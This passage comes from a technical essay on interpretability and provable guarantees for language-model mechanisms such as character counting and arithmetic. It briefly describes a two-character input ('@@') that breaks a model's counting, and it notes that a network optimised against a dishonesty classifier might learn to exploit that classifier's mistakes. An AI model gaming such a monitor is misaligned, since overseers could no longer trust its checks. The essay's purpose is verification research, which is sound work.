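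The model stores the count as a position on a curve that lies in about six dimensions and resembles a truncated Fourier series. Ideally, each count's representation would be similar to those of its neighbours and unrelated to those of distant counts. Describing such a sharp peak in similarity takes many waves, and six dimensions have room for only a few. Leaving out the rest produces ripples, so some distant counts have slightly similar representations. A Fourier description explains at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible description with the same number of components.

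Gurnee and colleagues also compare part of their description to a spline. Ten crosscoder features, each active over a range of counts, trace the curve with mild kinks where one feature is replaced by the next. But the kinks come from the crosscoder's description, so they are not evidence that Claude interpolates.

After the second layer, a probe that reads the count from the model's activations is typically off by five characters. In the study's main example, 42 of 50 characters are used and the next word needs ten, so the decision depends on a difference of two characters. Later layers sharpen the representation, and an analyst would have to follow the error through them to prove the decision correct.

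The study also found inputs that break the mechanism. Inserting the characters "@@", a marker used in files that compare versions of code, interfered with the counting heads, and the model stopped predicting the line break. Of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried, most had a moderate effect and a few were very disruptive. A useful error bound would have to exclude such inputs, which would require a way to recognise them.

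### The heuristics objection

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models have no single method for arithmetic. They studied four models, including GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3, and found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the models' arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, they assigned 91% of these neurons to simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". Each rule slightly raises the logits of matching answers, and the right answer ends up with the highest logit because many rules raise it. They call this a "bag of heuristics" and consider Fourier features only part of it.

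Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other sums. The rules therefore matter, but this test cannot distinguish a patchwork of rules from a Fourier sum. Neurons in a Fourier sum also respond most strongly to particular inputs, and removing them would reduce accuracy most on those inputs. The two accounts partly describe the same neurons in different words, since a rule such as "the answer ends in 4" is a pattern with period 10. They differ on whether the neurons' contributions combine systematically.

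In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in four models. For example, they gave a model 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the activity of the units group with its activity on 261 + 512, which is 773. The model's answer changed to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such replacements produced exactly the intended change in 51% of sums for the units group, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates were about half as high in the 70-billion-parameter version. The groups are also large, together containing about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B, and the main experiments avoided sums that require carrying.

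Work from 2026 hasn't settled the dispute. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) builds on the heuristics account. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that heuristics best explain how models compare quantities, but adds that the same model could also use exact calculation.

A patchwork of unrelated rules would lack most of what an error theorem uses. In piecewise-linear interpolation, one formula bounds the error on every piece because all the pieces follow the same rule, but unrelated rules have no shared formula. The scheme's truncation error would be undefined, because there would be no exact quantity that the sum of the rules approximates. Nor could wave analysis show that the rules' errors cancel. An analyst could still compare the network with the correct answers, but would have to check each combination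 of active rules separately. For two numbers up to 100, it would be simpler to run the model on all 10,000 sums.

Some patchworks have simple guarantees. Baeumel and colleagues describe an earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along two paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. For 47 + 38, a rough estimate of 82 and a last digit of 5 give 85, the number nearest to 82 that ends in 5. Combining the paths always gives the exact answer if the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 79, which is off by 6, would give 75.

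*The Shape of Addition* uses a similar idea to explain why models' answers are often off by one. In its account, a noisy internal value for the carry crosses a rounding threshold and changes the digit. A bound on the noise would guarantee a correct answer whenever the value is far enough from a threshold.

### Finding schemes automatically

All these mechanisms took skilled people a lot of work to find. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions but made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They found the right ones with the help of crosscoder features, but dozens of these features looked alike until the researchers tested them on specially made text. They say their geometric analysis took a lot of researcher time, and they present it as proof that such structure exists, not as a general method. The models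 in these studies came out between 2021 and 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes may perform addition differently, so an analyst might have to repeat the work for each new model.

Automated methods already produce descriptions of a model's calculations, but usually in many small pieces. Gurnee and colleagues call the complication this adds a "complexity tax". In the line-breaking study, they reduced it by recognising that ten features lay along one curve. In a proof generated directly from the features, the extra complexity would add error terms, and crosscoder-based proofs do not yet give useful bounds for a whole network. Goodfire says it is developing methods to find mechanisms like the addition module at scale.

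Writing the proofs is becoming much less laborious. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, had taken 20 person-years. Similar methods could produce the programs behind compact proofs and prove that the bounds those programs compute are valid.

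AI systems could also search for the schemes by proposing a map from the weights to a scheme, measuring the residual, and trying again. A compact proof holds even if the interpretation behind it is wrong, so people would need to trust only the proof checker, the statement being proved and the arithmetic, not the AI system's account of the mechanism. No published system does this for a language model, and a better search would not remove the computation needed to bound random-looking remainders.

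### Behaviours without a specification

A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from definitions, but not that the definitions describe what people want. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This statement needs little interpretation because a programming language has precise rules for what counts as a memory error. No comparable rules exist for whether an answer is honest, harmless or good advice, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't help people write such rules.

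Only part of the line-breaking task has a precise target. The number of characters on a line and whether a given word fits are exactly defined, but the correct next token also depends on which word comes next, and no formula gives that. A guarantee could therefore cover the counting but not the whole prediction. Gurnee and colleagues note that a model with a perfect count would still sometimes be wrong because it predicted a different word.

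One way around this is to use another model as the target, for example a classifier trained to recognise dishonest answers. A proof could then show that a network never produces an answer the classifier rejects. But that guarantee would inherit every mistake the classifier makes, and optimisation might lead the network to produce exactly the answers the classifier misjudges.

Narrower specifications are more promising. One could try to prove that a model's answer to a calculation doesn't depend on the name of the person asking, or that changing one field of a form cannot change a decision by more than a set amount. These properties can be specified without a list of correct answers, but they leave out most of what people mean by good behaviour.

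### Inputs without a known distribution

Even addition has an unlimited number of inputs if the question can be worded in any way. Llama correctly answered 81% of questions about the next 12 months when they had the standard wording, but only 19% when Feucht and colleagues reworded them as problems about a pregnant woman's due date. A proof about the standard wording would not cover the due-date wording, and nobody can list all the wordings that users might choose.

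A worst-case guarantee over all possible text would not require a known input distribution, but it would often be false, because the string "@@" alone can disrupt counting.

A more practical option is to guarantee one module under a condition on its inputs. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle of period 10. Suppose the two numbers entering the addition module are each within 6° of their correct positions, and the module adds at most 5° of error. The result is then within 17° of the correct position, which is less than half the spacing, so it is closer to the right last digit than to any other. The guarantee covers every wording that brings both numbers to the module within the 6° limit.

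The condition still has to hold when the model is in use. Software could measure how far the inputs are from the nearest valid positions on each circle and flag an answer when the distance is too large. This check would miss a number that an earlier layer had placed close to a valid position, but the wrong one. *The Shape of Addition* reports a related method that detects and corrects some errors by comparing two internal signals while the model runs. The method provides no guarantee, but its results suggest that internal checks can find mistakes that aren't apparent from the final answer.

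### The nearest uses

Scientific models with known equations are probably the closest to a useful guarantee. The equation defines the target, physical limits bound the inputs, and numerical analysts have already proved error theorems for many of the problems. Researchers have recovered Green's functions from the weights of simple networks trained on such equations. A guarantee would help in practice when a network replaces a solver that is too slow to run for every case. The main difficulty is extending the analysis from a single matrix to the nonlinear networks that people use.

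Arithmetic modules are the best candidates within language models. The target is exact and, as in the toy networks, a computer can check every sum of small numbers. A calculator is a better way to get reliable sums, so the main value would be to learn whether the method works in a large model at all. The next steps are fairly clear:

- derive the output of the 28 neurons from their weights
- measure the residual on every sum, with the circles at natural size
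- explain how later layers convert the result into an answer, which Feucht and colleagues left for future work

The specification problem does not arise for single layers, because the original layer can serve as the target for a simpler substitute. For example, one could ask how much the output of Llama's layer 18 can change on arithmetic prompts if only the 28 addition neurons remain. In the experiment that kept only those neurons, accuracy fell by about eight percentage points, so the change matters for some sums, especially those with two large numbers. A proven bound could identify the sums for which the replacement is safe, if it also accounted for how the change affects later layers.
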